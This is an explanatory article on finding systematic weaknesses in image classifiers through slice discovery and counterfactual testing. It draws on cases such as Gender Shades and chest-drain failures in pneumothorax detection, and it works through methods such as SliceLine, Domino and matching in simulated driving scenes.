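# Counterfactual testing of image classifiers: finding systematic weaknesses and using the results in safety arguments

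## What a systematic weakness is and what a counterfactual test asks

Counterfactual testing is a way to find out when and why an image classifier fails. A tester compares the classifier's outputs on images that differ in one property, such as the weather or a person's clothing, and are otherwise as alike as possible. The method matters most in fields such as driving and medical diagnosis, where a classifier with a high average score may still fail often on one recognisable kind of image.

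An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label from a fixed list, for example "cat" or "dog". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which developers train on labelled examples instead of writing rules for them. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers until its outputs mostly match the labels. *Testing DNN Image Classifiers for Confusion & Bias Errors* (Tian, Zhong and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual practice of dividing one collection of labelled images into three parts, one for training, one for tuning the settings, and one held back to measure accuracy. The held-back part is the test set, and the error rate is the share of its images that the classifier labels wrongly. Because all three parts typically come from the same collection, a kind of picture that is rare in training will also be rare in the test set. The model under test is the classifier,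 or other vision model, whose failures a tester is looking for.

### Averages and slices

Suppose a model misclassifies 200 of the 10,000 images in a test set, an error rate of 2%. Of the 10,000 images, 200 show a person wearing a hat. The model made 60 errors on those and 140 on the other 9,800, so its error rate is 30% on people in hats and about 1.4% on everything else. Images with hats account for 30% of the errors but only 2% of the test set, so even if the model had misclassified all of them, the overall error rate would have risen only to 3.4%.

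A slice is a subset of images defined by shared properties that a person can describe, such as "person wearing a hat". Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, give each image *i* an error value *e*ᵢ, which is 1 if the model got it wrong and 0 if not. The error rate of a slice *S* is then the average of those values:

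error(*S*) = (1/|*S*|) × Σ *e*ᵢ, summed over the images in *S*

The goal is to find slices where this number is significantly worse than the same average over the whole test set. They also point out that this condition alone is trivial to meet, because anyone can group all the misclassified images into one slice with a 100% error rate and learn nothing from it. A useful slice needs a description that someone could apply to a new image before seeing the model's prediction.

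A systematic weakness is a slice on which the model does markedly worse than its average, repeatably and not by chance. Chance is easy to rule out in the hat example, because at a 2% error rate, 200 images should produce about four errors, and the model made 60. It is harder to rule out in small slices. A model that errs on 2% of images of every kind will still make at least one error in a batch of ten about 18% of the time, which gives that batch an error rate of at least 10%. A tester who looks through hundreds of small slices will find some with high error rates by chance alone, so a suspected weakness needs to be retested on fresh images. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026), an automatic method for finding slices, addresses the same problem by ranking them. Its score favours slices whose images resemble one another and are misclassified in the same way, and it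 penalises very small slices.

There seems to be no agreed threshold for "markedly". *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (Liu, Bhatia and Fetit, 2026) compares images of the same class with and without an attribute, and requires a much higher error rate where the attribute is present. To test whether their method could recover known weaknesses, Liu and colleagues planted some in chest X-ray classifiers, keeping only models with an accuracy gap of at least 10% between the two groups. How much a weakness matters also depends on how often the condition occurs in use and on the claim a safety argument has to support.

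### Early documented cases

Public reports of such failures predate most of the research on them. The list of reports that Tian and colleagues compiled begins in January 2010 with a Nikon camera whose blink detection favoured Caucasian faces.

The best-known early measurement is *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, February 2018), which tested three commercial systems that classify the gender of a face. The error rate reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women and never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. This gap would have been hard to find with existing test sets, because 79.6% and 86.2% of the subjects in the two that Buolamwini and Gebru examined were lighter-skinned. They had to assemble a more balanced set of faces, with enough darker-skinned women to measure the error rate for that group.

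*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a model that detects pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, on chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewing the model's mistakes noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. The team then labelled the drains and measured the area under the ROC curve (AUC) separately for cases with and without one. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. Since 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had a drain, the overall AUC mostly reflected the easier group. Those cases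 were also less urgent, because patients with a drain are already being treated, while an untreated pneumothorax can kill.

Models newer than those of 2019 still have this weakness. Li, Dapamede and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models*, tested eight large pretrained vision models on small pneumothoraces. With only a simple classifying layer trained on top, two of the models detected about 96% of the cases that had a chest tube. On cases without a tube, none of the eight did better than random guessing. Further training of the whole network raised one model to a modest 72% on those cases.

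### Why a weak slice leaves its cause open

Finding a slice and finding its cause are usually separate problems, and Konforti and colleagues treat them that way, though the chest-drain case may suggest otherwise. In *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?*, DeVries, Misra and colleagues (2019) found that public object-recognition systems did relatively poorly on household items common in low-income countries. But a country's income is not visible in a photograph. After looking at the failures, the researchers suspected that some objects, such as dish soap, look different in those countries, and that others appear in unfamiliar surroundings, such as a toothbrush outside a bathroom. The slice alone does not show how much each of these contributes.

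Gannamaneni, Mock and Akila (2023), in *Assessing Systematic Weaknesses of DNNs using Counterfactuals*, illustrate the problem with a classifier that tells cats from dogs and does badly on one breed of dog. The breed's appearance might be the cause. But the breed might also be small, and the model might struggle with small dogs of any breed. Or many of the photographs of that breed might come from a different camera model, and the model might struggle with images from that camera. Size and camera are potential confounders, which are properties that change along with the chosen one, in this case breed, and may be the real cause of the failure. Small size belongs to the breed and will come with it in any new set of photographs, whereas the camera difference is an accident of how this set was gathered.

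The distinction matters because developers commonly respond to a weak slice by collecting more images of that kind and retraining. If the camera caused the errors, a developer who pays for thousands of photographs of the breed will have wasted most of the money.

Splitting the data by every property at once is impractical for more than a few properties. Ten yes-or-no properties already give 1,024 combinations, so a slice of 200 images would leave most of them empty. Splitting also works only for properties that somebody recorded. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) makes this point about hospital data, where characteristics of the image signal can degrade performance without appearing in any clinical record.

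Several fairness studies had found that chest X-ray classifiers perform differently on men and women, even when the training data contained both sexes equally. Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Slicing Through Bias*, clustered the X-rays by the model's internal representation of them and found that the best and worst groups differed in how many patients had chest drains. Drains were also unevenly distributed between the sexes. In one dataset, among patients without a pneumothorax, 23.0% of men and 14.7% of women had a drain. The performance gap between men and women was significant in a test set with the natural distribution of drains (p < 0.001), but not in one where drains were equally common in both sexes (p > 0.1). Drains therefore appear to be a confounder that explains most of the gap, although a non-significant result does not show that the gap is zero, and Olesen and colleagues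 mention that differences in patients' other diseases might also play a part.

### The counterfactual question

Balancing the drains was an attempt to find out whether the model's answer would still be right if only one property were different. In *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) ask the fairness version of this question, which is whether changing a protected attribute, all else being equal, would systematically change the output. A counterfactual test compares the model's results on images that differ in one chosen property and are otherwise as alike as possible. The image with the changed property is the counterfactual image.

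In the hat example, the tester would take the 200 images and obtain versions without hats. If the error rate drops from 30% to around 2%, hats are very likely part of the cause. If it stays near 30%, something else about those photographs is causing the errors, perhaps that most of them show people outdoors in hard sunlight. A drop to 15% would suggest that hats account for some of the failures and another property for the rest.

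The test makes sense only if the right answer is known for both images. The edit must therefore leave the correct answer unchanged, a requirement called label preservation. For example, removing a person's hat doesn't change the correct label, "person". Some researchers also use "counterfactual" for edits that change the correct answer. In *From Pixels to Concepts* (2026), which evaluates models that outline objects in pictures, an edit may change an object's material and therefore its correct name. This is also a legitimate test, but the tester must establish a new correct answer for each edited image.

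Researchers applied the question to the *Gender Shades* result within a year. In *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*, Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues (2018) took photographs of 212 dark-skinned women and lightened only the skin. One recolouring method corrected the result for 5 women whom a commercial classifier had labelled male, and another corrected it for 9. They concluded that skin tone by itself has a minimal effect. The effect is small as a share of all 212 women, but most of them had been classified correctly to begin with. The classifier's accuracy of 82.5% on this group implies about 37 errors, so lightening the skin corrected between one in seven and one in four of them, and most of the weakness still needed another explanation.

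Muthukumar and colleagues next tested hair, since 29 of 33 misclassified women had short hair. They had no good way to edit only the hairstyle, so they cropped the hair out of the pictures. The commercial service did not accept such crops, so they ran this experiment on different classifiers. The gap remained, and they ruled hair out. Two years later, Balakrishnan and colleagues generated synthetic faces in which hair length and skin tone varied independently, and asked people to judge each face. On two classifiers they had trained themselves, an ordinary comparison of groups pointed to gender and skin colour as the sources of error, while the matched faces pointed to gender, hair length, age and facial hair. The two studies agree that skin colour mattered less than the slice suggested, but they disagree about hair. Because they used different classifiers and methods, these results alone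 don't show which finding about hair holds more generally.

### Tests, explanations and adversarial examples

Two other ideas share vocabulary with the counterfactual test, and sometimes software as well.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would alter a decision. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, gives the example of a rejected loan applicant who learns that the bank's system would have approved the loan if they had earned €5,000 more a year and had one fewer outstanding loan. Formally, the counterfactual is the closest input that receives a different output. The new output may be correct. If someone redraws a handwritten 6 until the classifier returns 5, the redrawn digit may well be a 5.

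An adversarial example is a slightly changed input that the model gets wrong, typically through a change so small that people do not notice it. Attackers use such inputs to fool a system. Both kinds of input can come out of the same calculation, which looks for the *x*′ that minimises

*d*(*x*, *x*′) + *λ* · *d*′(*f*(*x*′), *y*)

Here *x* is the original input, *f* is the model and *y* is the output that the searcher wants. The first term keeps the new input close to the old one, the second pulls the model's output towards *y*, and *λ* sets the balance between them.

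Because of this shared formula, *Semantics and explanation* (Browne and Swift, 2020) treats counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples as formally equivalent. It argues that they differ in meaning, because people can make sense of a change in salary but not of a change in thousands of pixel values. Freiesleben disagrees, and imagines a classifier that is always right. The search would still find counterfactual explanations for it, such as a 9 that closely resembles a given 3, but no adversarial examples, because nothing can fool it. Only the definition of an adversarial example therefore requires the classifier to be wrong. This argument seems sound. *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) finds that popular methods for producing the two are equivalent under certain conditions. That finding is compatible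 with Freiesleben's argument, because methods can be equivalent even when the definitions differ.

In a counterfactual test, the tester changes a property that should not matter and records whether the classifier's answer stays right. Freiesleben's perfect classifier would pass every such test. *LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023), which presents a system for generating test images, illustrates the difference between an explanation and a test with a classifier that detects smiles. An explanation might show that bending the lips changes the output, as it should. In a test, the tester would change the person's hair colour to see whether the output changes. An unchanged answer is informative here, so by testing many images the tester can measure how often changing the property makes the model fail. A search that stops only once the output has changed cannot supply that rate, because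 the output has changed in every image it returns.

### Where the comparison images come from

Testers can't photograph the same moment twice with only one thing changed, so they approximate this in several ways. Matching uses existing pictures, pairing each image in the slice with the most similar one outside it. Rendering uses a simulator to draw the same scene again with one setting changed. Generation from text, the method Prabhu and colleagues use, has a language model alter one detail of a photograph's caption and an image generator redraw the photograph to fit. A classifier-guided search uses the classifier's output to steer edits towards a change of prediction, and the tester then works out which property changed. With a causal model, the tester first writes down which properties cause which others, so that adding rain to a scene also wets the road.

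## Choosing which image properties to test

A counterfactual test changes one property of an image, so the tester first has to choose which one. A street photograph has too many properties to test them all, from the weather and the camera to the colour of each pedestrian's coat. Testers can either list candidates in advance, based on the conditions in which the system has to work, or search the model's errors for groups of similar images, which is known as slice discovery.

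### Lists from the operational design domain

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of stated conditions in which a system has to work. The idea comes from automated driving. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) explains that in this field an ODD covers environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions, and the traffic or road features that must be present or absent. Safety guidance for cars and aircraft increasingly relies on ODDs. Each condition in an ODD suggests a property to vary. If a car has to drive at night and in rain, a tester should compare night with day and rain with dry weather.

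A model that detects pedestrians also needs a description of pedestrians. Gannamaneni and colleagues took theirs from a vocabulary other researchers had proposed for automated driving. Their list has gender, age, skin colour, clothing colour, blur, occlusion (whether something partly hides the person) and size. For railway images, they added whether the person is a construction worker. They acknowledge that the vocabulary does not yet capture every feature relevant to safety.

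*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) points out that engineers often use machine learning because they cannot specify the domain fully. The boundaries they do specify don't always match the conditions that affect a model's errors. For example, "light rain" is a sensible limit for a vehicle, but the model's errors may depend on drops on the lens.

Testers also have to compare their list of properties with the available images. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) distinguishes completeness (whether the data cover the combinations of conditions in the domain) from representativeness (whether those conditions appear in the prescribed proportions). Completeness matters more for finding weaknesses, since a representative test set may contain only three photographs of snow if snow is rare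 in the domain.

### How quickly combinations multiply

Many weaknesses involve two properties together, such as dark clothing at night. With *n* two-valued properties, the number of slices that fix *k* of them is

C(*n*, *k*) × 2ᵏ

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* properties out of *n*. Nine properties give 18 slices when taken singly and 36 × 4 = 144 when taken in pairs, for a total of 162. Taking them in threes adds another 672.

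Real lists grow faster, because many properties have more than two values. The method in *HiBug2* (2025) has a language model propose descriptive tags and then searches their combinations. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) ran this method on a set of object-detection errors and got 183 slices with one tag, 713 with two and 2,770 with three.

The usual remedy is to set a minimum number of images per slice. If "rain at night" has too few, so does every narrower slice, such as "rain at night with a cyclist", and the search can skip them all. Testers can also merge properties before they start, although *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) warns that merging must not hide distinctions relevant to safety. Merging dusk and night into "dark", for example, would hide a weakness that appears only at dusk. Skipped combinations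 remain untested, and the model has often had little training on rare combinations. Generated images can fill some of these gaps, and a method called PromptAttack uses them to search combinations.

### Searching over named properties

Suppose a table records each image's properties and whether the model got it wrong. The search for weak slices is then a search over rows and columns, and methods built for ordinary business data can do it. One of these is SliceLine, which Sagadeeva and Boehm published in 2021. It begins with single properties, moves on to pairs and larger combinations, and ranks the slices by a score. In the simplified form that Gannamaneni and colleagues give, the score of a slice *S* in a test set *D* is

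score(*S*) = *α* × (error(*S*) − error(*D*)) / error(*D*) − (1 − *α*) × (|*D*| − |*S*|) / |*S*|

The first term raises the score of slices with a high error rate relative to the average, and the second lowers the score of small slices. The parameter *α*, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two terms and defaults to 0.95. In the earlier example of 200 people in hats among 10,000 images, with error rates of 30% and 2%, the first term is 0.95 × 14 = 13.3 and the second is 0.05 × 49 = 2.45, so the slice scores 10.85. A slice of 20 images with the same error rate would score −11.65. The size penalty helps keep small accidental clusters from ranking highly, but it also lowers the rank of a severe weakness in a rare condition.

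The size penalty does not rule out chance findings. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018) noted this problem in an earlier tool of this kind.

### From images to a table: labelling and correcting

Photographs rarely come with such a table, and paying people to fill one in is expensive. Gannamaneni and colleagues automated the job in three steps.

The first step was to label the images with CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on images and their captions that can score how well a phrase fits a picture. For each property, CLIP selects the best-fitting value, such as "wearing a hat" or "not wearing a hat". Some of these labels are wrong, which makes the results less accurate. If bare-headed people are easier to classify and many of the images labelled "wearing a hat" show bare heads, the measured error rate for hats will be too low.

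The next step corrects for that dilution. A person checks 60 images per label to estimate its precision, which is the share of images with that label that really have the property. Let *p* be the precision of the label "hat" and *q* the precision of "no hat". If *e*(hat) and *e*(no hat) are the model's observed error rates on the two labelled groups, then the error rate on images that really show a hat is approximately

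(*q* × *e*(hat) − (1 − *p*) × *e*(no hat)) / (*p* + *q* − 1)

If the precisions are 0.60 and 0.95 and the observed errors are 30% and 5%, the numerator is 0.95 × 0.30 − 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.265 and the denominator is 0.55. The corrected error rate is therefore about 48% for images with a hat, and the same reasoning gives about 2.7% for images without one. As a check, 60% of 48.2% plus 40% of 2.7% is the observed 30%.

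The correction multiplies the observed gap between the two groups by 1/(*p* + *q* − 1), which in this case widens it from 25 points to about 45. The factor grows without limit as *p* + *q* approaches 1. When *p* + *q* equals 1, hats are equally common in both labelled groups and the labels carry no information, so the method discards slices where *p* + *q* is close to 1.

The formula also assumes that the model under test does equally well on the hats CLIP recognised and the hats CLIP missed. But both models may fail on the same images, such as dim photographs, and Gannamaneni and colleagues found that the assumption does not always hold. Their full equation has extra terms to account for this, but estimating them takes so much manual work that the automated version leaves them out.

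In the last step, SliceLine searches the table twice, once with the observed error rates and once with the corrected ones, and the method merges the two rankings. The researchers tested this on artificial tables of 200,000 rows and nine properties, in which they had planted weaknesses. About 30 of the 162 slices counted as weak. With accurate labels, the method found nearly all of the weak slices. With poor labels, the merged ranking found considerably more of them than the uncorrected search, but also produced some false alarms.

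### Hats and pedestrians

The first real test used CelebA, a collection of 202,599 celebrity photographs with human annotations for 40 attributes. A general image classifier should have labeled every image "person", and it did so for 94.44% of them. All seven top-ranked weak slices included a hat. CelebA's annotations allowed the researchers to compare their estimates with the true error rates.

| Slice | Observed error | Corrected error | True error |
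|---|---|---|---|
| Hat, female | 38% | 61% | 69% |
| Hat, young | 34% | 54% | 50% |
| Hat, no beard | 33% | 69% | 51% |
| Hat, not smiling | 36% | 60% | 45% |

The observed error was too low in all seven slices, and the corrected error was too high in six. For people in hats who were not smiling, the observed error was closer to the true error. The correction did better at ranking slices, since the seven included the six with the highest true error. Gannamaneni and colleagues argue that overestimating an error is safer than underestimating it. This is reasonable when someone will check the search results, but overestimation makes the corrected percentages poor estimates of reliability.

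The classifier often labeled these pictures "artifact", probably because it classified the hat as the main object. A hat is an artifact, so part of this weakness comes from allowing only one label per picture.

The researchers then searched for pedestrians that three other vision models had missed. They cropped each pedestrian out of the scene and dropped the smallest ones, which neither CLIP nor a person could label reliably.

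On BDD100k, a dataset of driving scenes, an object detector did worst on the slice of pedestrians who were partly hidden and not blurry, with a corrected error of 22% against an average of about 6%. On Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, a second model had a corrected error of 10.5% on adults with dark skin, against an average of about 1.5%. A third model, tested on railway scenes, missed about 64% of pedestrians overall and 87% of young ones.

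These results vary in strength, and the BDD100k ranking is the weakest. All five of its top slices include "not blurry". The estimated precision was only 0.48 for that label and 0.71 for "blurry", so the correction multiplies any observed gap by more than five. In the railway data, the reported error for young people with dark skin is 100%, but the reported gap to the average implies an impossible corrected value of about 110%. The Cityscapes labels were somewhat better, with a precision of 0.55 for "dark skin" and 0.95 for "white", so the correction doubles the observed gap. That result is well worth investigating, though the size of the gap is uncertain.

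### Searching without a list

Slice discovery can also work without named properties. A neural network turns each image into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and similar images tend to have similar embeddings. Spotlight, from 2021, for example, searches the embeddings in the final layers of the model under test for dense regions with many errors. It doesn't describe what the images in a region share, so a person has to look at them and work that out.

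Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, used embeddings from CLIP and similar models, which place pictures and phrases in the same space. Domino first embeds the images, then sorts them into groups and finally describes each group. To sort them, it fits a statistical model that rates how well an image belongs to a group by

P(embedding) × P(correct label)^*γ* × P(prediction)^*γ*

where each probability is for that group. Images therefore end up together if they look alike and the classifier treats them alike, for example by calling them all "bird" when there is no bird. A larger *γ* gives more weight to the kind of error and less to appearance. To describe a group, Domino averages its embeddings, subtracts the average for the most common class and picks the phrase that lies closest to the remainder.

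To measure how often this works, Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 test cases with known weak slices, using photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Some slices were rare in training, some broke a correlation that the classifier could have relied on, and some had many wrong labels. Domino, the best method of 2022, found only 36% of the weak slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that such tools could give a false sense of security.

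Later methods do better on the tests their developers report. GH-ESD, from December 2025, has a language model describe possible failure conditions in plain language, such as "bicycle at night", and draws others from the images' captions. A second model, which processes both images and text, scores how well each object fits each description. The method keeps a description if errors become more frequent as the fit improves.

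Zhang and colleagues tested GH-ESD on errors of object detectors, which three researchers had sorted into 21 kinds. On average, 73% of the ten images that GH-ESD matched most strongly to a known slice belonged to it, compared with 63% for HiBug2. GH-ESD needed 102 sentences, while HiBug2 produced 3,666 tag combinations. Unlike separate tags, sentences can express relations such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person".

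The 36% figure counts slices found and the 73% figure counts correct images among the top ten, so together they don't show that discovery has improved. Zhang and colleagues also replaced every detector error outside the known slices with the right answer, so the methods faced none of the unrelated errors that real data contain. Even scores on the same measure depend heavily on the set-up. On Waterbirds, a standard set of land and water birds shown against land or water, Domino scores 1.00 in Zhang and colleagues' comparison and 0.53 on an ordinary network in Konforti and colleagues' comparison. Zhang and colleagues provide better evidence of progress by running both methods on a harder set with several planted correlations, where Domino scored between 0.24 and 0.27 and GH-ESD between 0.64 and 0.69.

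Much of GH-ESD's performance comes from sentences that the language model wrote from a description of the task, which are close to a list written in advance. These sentences scored 0.62 by themselves, while those drawn from the images scored 0.21.

### What each approach misses

Testing a fixed list of properties can reveal only weaknesses related to those properties. Chest drains, for example, would probably not have been on a list of patient characteristics before a radiologist noticed they were missing in the pneumothorax study. Discovery methods can find weaknesses that a list would miss, but the groups of images they return may be impossible to describe. Gannamaneni and colleagues ran two such methods, Domino and Spotlight, on the CelebA classifier. Domino's top group had 11,726 images and contained 64% of all the model's errors, with descriptions such as "a photo of the vocalist person".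 Spotlight's top group had an error rate of 92% and no description. The researchers looked at samples from each group but could not tell what set it apart. A tester can't use such a group in a counterfactual test, because there is no named property to change.

Automatic explanations can also be wrong. *VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that clusters an object detector's errors and uses language models to explain each cluster. For one group of dog pictures, the explanation was that the detector had mistaken towels and pillows for parts of a dog. Yan and colleagues thought it more likely that these objects were hiding part of the dog, which would call for a different test.

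VISLIX lets experts look for slices that its algorithm missed. One expert examining a person detector noticed a dense cluster that the algorithm had not marked as a slice, and found that it contained mostly people with horses. Another suspected that snow was a problem for a car detector and typed in a query. The resulting slice had 5 false alarms and 8 missed cars, and its reported precision and recall imply only 3 correct detections. However, the query searched only descriptions of errors, and the tool then added correct detections nearby in the embedding space. A slice built this way will tend to show a high error rate even if the detector works well in snow, so the result is a reason to collect more snowy pictures and measure the error rate on those.

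Both approaches can only find weaknesses involving properties that appear in the test images. If no test image contains snow, listing snow as a property produces an empty slice, and discovery has no errors on snowy images to group. Zhang, HaoChen and colleagues (2023) partly solved this in *Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models Using Language* by testing classifiers on sentences instead of images. This works for classifiers built on embeddings that images and text share, as in CLIP. For most other classifiers, the tester has to find or make the missing images.

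It makes sense to use both approaches. The list ensures that somebody has checked the stated conditions, and discovery can suggest properties to add to it.

### Why a discovered slice is still a hypothesis

In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) measured how often people draw the right conclusion from a discovered group. They showed 15 computer science students groups of pictures from Domino, from a similar method called PlaneSpot and from a random selection of errors. For each group, the students described where they thought the model did badly. The researchers gathered pictures that fitted each description and counted the description as correct if the model's accuracy on them was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy for that kind of object.

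Of the 136 descriptions with enough matching pictures, 51% were correct. The figure was 73% for Domino, 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for random errors, and only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. Groups that looked consistent were no more likely to lead to a correct description. When at least 15 of the 20 pictures shown fitted the description, it was correct 60% of the time, about the same as for all Domino and PlaneSpot groups. The three students who saw each of those groups all described it in the same way in only a quarter of cases.

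Johnson and colleagues suggest that this happens because the methods look for errors, so they may pick out only the failures from a kind of picture that the model usually handles well. Twenty misread pictures of trains in fog would look like a systematic weakness even if the model had read another 500 correctly. Retesting on fresh images guards against this mistake as well as against chance.

A description that passes this check may still name the wrong cause. Land birds in front of water are a well-known weak slice of Waterbirds, and the errors might come from the water, which is the obvious explanation, from the apparent size of the bird, or from both together. The model that Konforti and colleagues examined predicts named properties of the bird and its surroundings, then derives the class from them. It still classified about 80% of these pictures correctly. In one group of failures, it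 had wrongly predicted that the land birds were medium-sized, and about 94% of the medium-sized birds in the data are water birds. To separate these causes, a tester would put the same birds in front of land without changing their size, then change their size and leave the water in place, and compare the errors each time.

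## Matching similar images within an existing dataset

A tester can sometimes separate two possible causes using images already in the dataset. For example, a large collection of bird photographs may contain two birds of the same apparent size, one in front of water and one in front of land, and the tester can compare the model's results on them. Matching does this systematically by pairing each image in one slice with the most similar image in another. Gannamaneni and colleagues published a short algorithm for this in 2023 and tried it on pedestrians in simulated street scenes.

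### An example by hand

Suppose a vision model is scored from 0 to 1 on each pedestrian and scores poorly on people with umbrellas. The dataset has three people with umbrellas and four without. It also records each person's distance from the camera and the visible share of their body, both rescaled to between 0 and 1.

| Person | Umbrella | Distance | Visible share | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
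| A | yes | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| B | yes | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.35 |
| C | yes | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| D | no | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.90 |
| E | no | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.85 |
| F | no | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.80 |
| G | no | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.45 |

The people without umbrellas average 0.75 and those with umbrellas average 0.30, so the plain difference is 0.45. But three of the four people without umbrellas are close to the camera and almost fully visible, and nobody with an umbrella is.

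For each of A, B and C, the tester now finds the most similar person without an umbrella, which is G in all three cases. G stands at the same distance as A and differs by 0.1 in visibility. G is also 0.1 away from B. But C and G are √(0.2² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.54 apart, which is too far for a fair comparison, so the tester drops C. The two remaining pairs have differences of 0.05 and 0.10, and their average, 0.075, is the matched difference. Most of the original gap is gone, so distance and visibility probably explain more of it than umbrellas do. The comparison doesn't show whether umbrellas matter for people like C, who are far away and mostly hidden.

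### The algorithm

The full method takes two slices, *X* and *Y*, from a dataset in which every entry has a performance value *P* and a list of recorded properties. The plain difference is

plain(*X*, *Y*) = mean of *P* over *X* − mean of *P* over *Y*

The algorithm then goes through the smaller slice and finds the nearest entry in the larger slice for each of its members. It measures the distance over the recorded properties, leaving out the one that defines the slices:

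dist(*x*, *y*) = √ Σ (*x*ₖ − *y*ₖ)², summed over the properties *k*

Each numerical property runs from 0 to 1. A pair counts only if its distance is at most a cut-off, which Gannamaneni and colleagues set at 0.2. If *m* pairs remain, the matched difference is

matched(*X*, *Y*) = (1/*m*) × Σ (*P*(*x*) − *P*(*y*)), summed over the *m* pairs

If no pair remains, the algorithm returns no result. One entry in the larger slice can serve in several pairs, as G did.

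With five properties, the largest possible distance is √5, or about 2.24. With a cut-off of 0.2, two images can still match if one property differs by a fifth of its range and the other four agree exactly, or if all five differ by about 9% of their range.

The method takes little compute, because the model under test does not have to process any new images. It also avoids splitting the data by every combination of properties.

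Matching is useful only if the recorded properties are related to performance. To check this, Gannamaneni and colleagues paired every pedestrian in their dataset with another and measured the standard deviation of the differences in score. Similar pedestrians got more similar scores, but the effect was modest. The standard deviation was about 0.35 for random pairs. Choosing the most similar partner on a single property reduced it by up to 13%, depending on the property, and adding more properties reduced it further, with diminishing returns.

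### Pedestrians in a simulated town

The images came from CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. CARLA has 26 ready-made pedestrian characters, 20 adults and six children, which it places around a virtual town. Gannamaneni, Houben and Akila had already added a sensor to the simulator that records which character each visible pedestrian is (*Semantic Concept Testing in Autonomous Driving by Extraction of Object-Level Annotations*, 2021). The 2023 study used 7,394 of these images, all from one small town, and 24,424 pedestrian entries.

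The model under test was DeepLabv3+, a segmentation model, which assigns each pixel of an image to a class such as "road" or "pedestrian". The performance value for each pedestrian was the intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of pixels marked as pedestrian in both the model's output and the correct answer, divided by the number marked in at least one of them. An IoU of 1 means the two areas match exactly, and 0 means they don't overlap.

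Gannamaneni and colleagues wanted to know whether some characters are inherently difficult. They took the four with the highest average IoU (characters 4, 8, 24 and 26) and the two with the lowest (9 and 23). They then matched on five properties: distance from the car, visible share, number of pixels, area of the bounding box (the rectangle drawn around the person) and horizontal position.

| Stronger character | Lead over 9, plain | Lead over 9, matched | Lead over 23, plain | Lead over 23, matched |
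|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.163 | 0.009 | 0.183 | 0.222 |
| 8 | 0.156 | 0.051 | 0.176 | 0.238 |
| 24 | 0.174 | 0.023 | 0.193 | 0.221 |
| 26 | 0.183 | −0.027 | 0.203 | 0.240 |

Pairing the same characters at random gave differences within about 0.01 of the unpaired ones, so pairing alone does not shrink a gap.

Matching affected the two weak characters very differently. Character 9 trails character 4 by 0.163 before matching and by only 0.009 after it. The researchers call all four of its matched differences negligible, which is a little generous for the comparison with character 8, where about a third of the gap remains. Character 23's deficit grows in every comparison, rising from 0.183 to 0.222 against character 4. A gap can grow when the weaker slice appears in easier conditions than the stronger one. Those conditions had raised character 23's average and hidden part of its weakness.

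### What each pattern means for collecting data

If a gap disappears after matching, collecting more images of the same kind is probably not worth the effort. The network had already been trained on about as many images of character 9 as of character 4, but it does much better on character 4. It also does better on character 8, despite having been trained on far fewer images of it. The researchers say the developer should instead look for whatever makes those particular pedestrians hard to outline.

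If the gap stays or grows, the tested property is a plausible cause, and more training images of character 23 might help. That character appears half as often in the training images as character 26, on which the network performs best. But rarity can't be the whole explanation, since character 8 is also rare and the network does well on it. Character 23 may be hard to tell from the background, in which case extra images might help less. Retraining the network with more of them and testing it again would show whether they help.

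### Using the unmatched remainder

Some members of the larger slice never serve as a match. In the umbrella example, these are D, E and F, which score 0.85 on average, while G scores 0.45. D, E and F are all close to the camera and almost fully visible, so distance and visibility are the obvious properties to test next.

Gannamaneni and colleagues split the stronger characters in the same way, using character 9 as the reference. The entries of character 4 that matched character 9's averaged 0.412, and the rest averaged 0.599. The two averages were 0.426 and 0.604 for character 24, and 0.377 and 0.616 for character 26. The strong characters therefore do about as badly as character 9 in the conditions where character 9 appears. Character 8 has fewer entries than character 9, so the algorithm splits character 9 when comparing the two. The entries of character 9 that matched character 8's averaged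 0.509 and the rest averaged 0.391, so the rest contain more of the hard cases.

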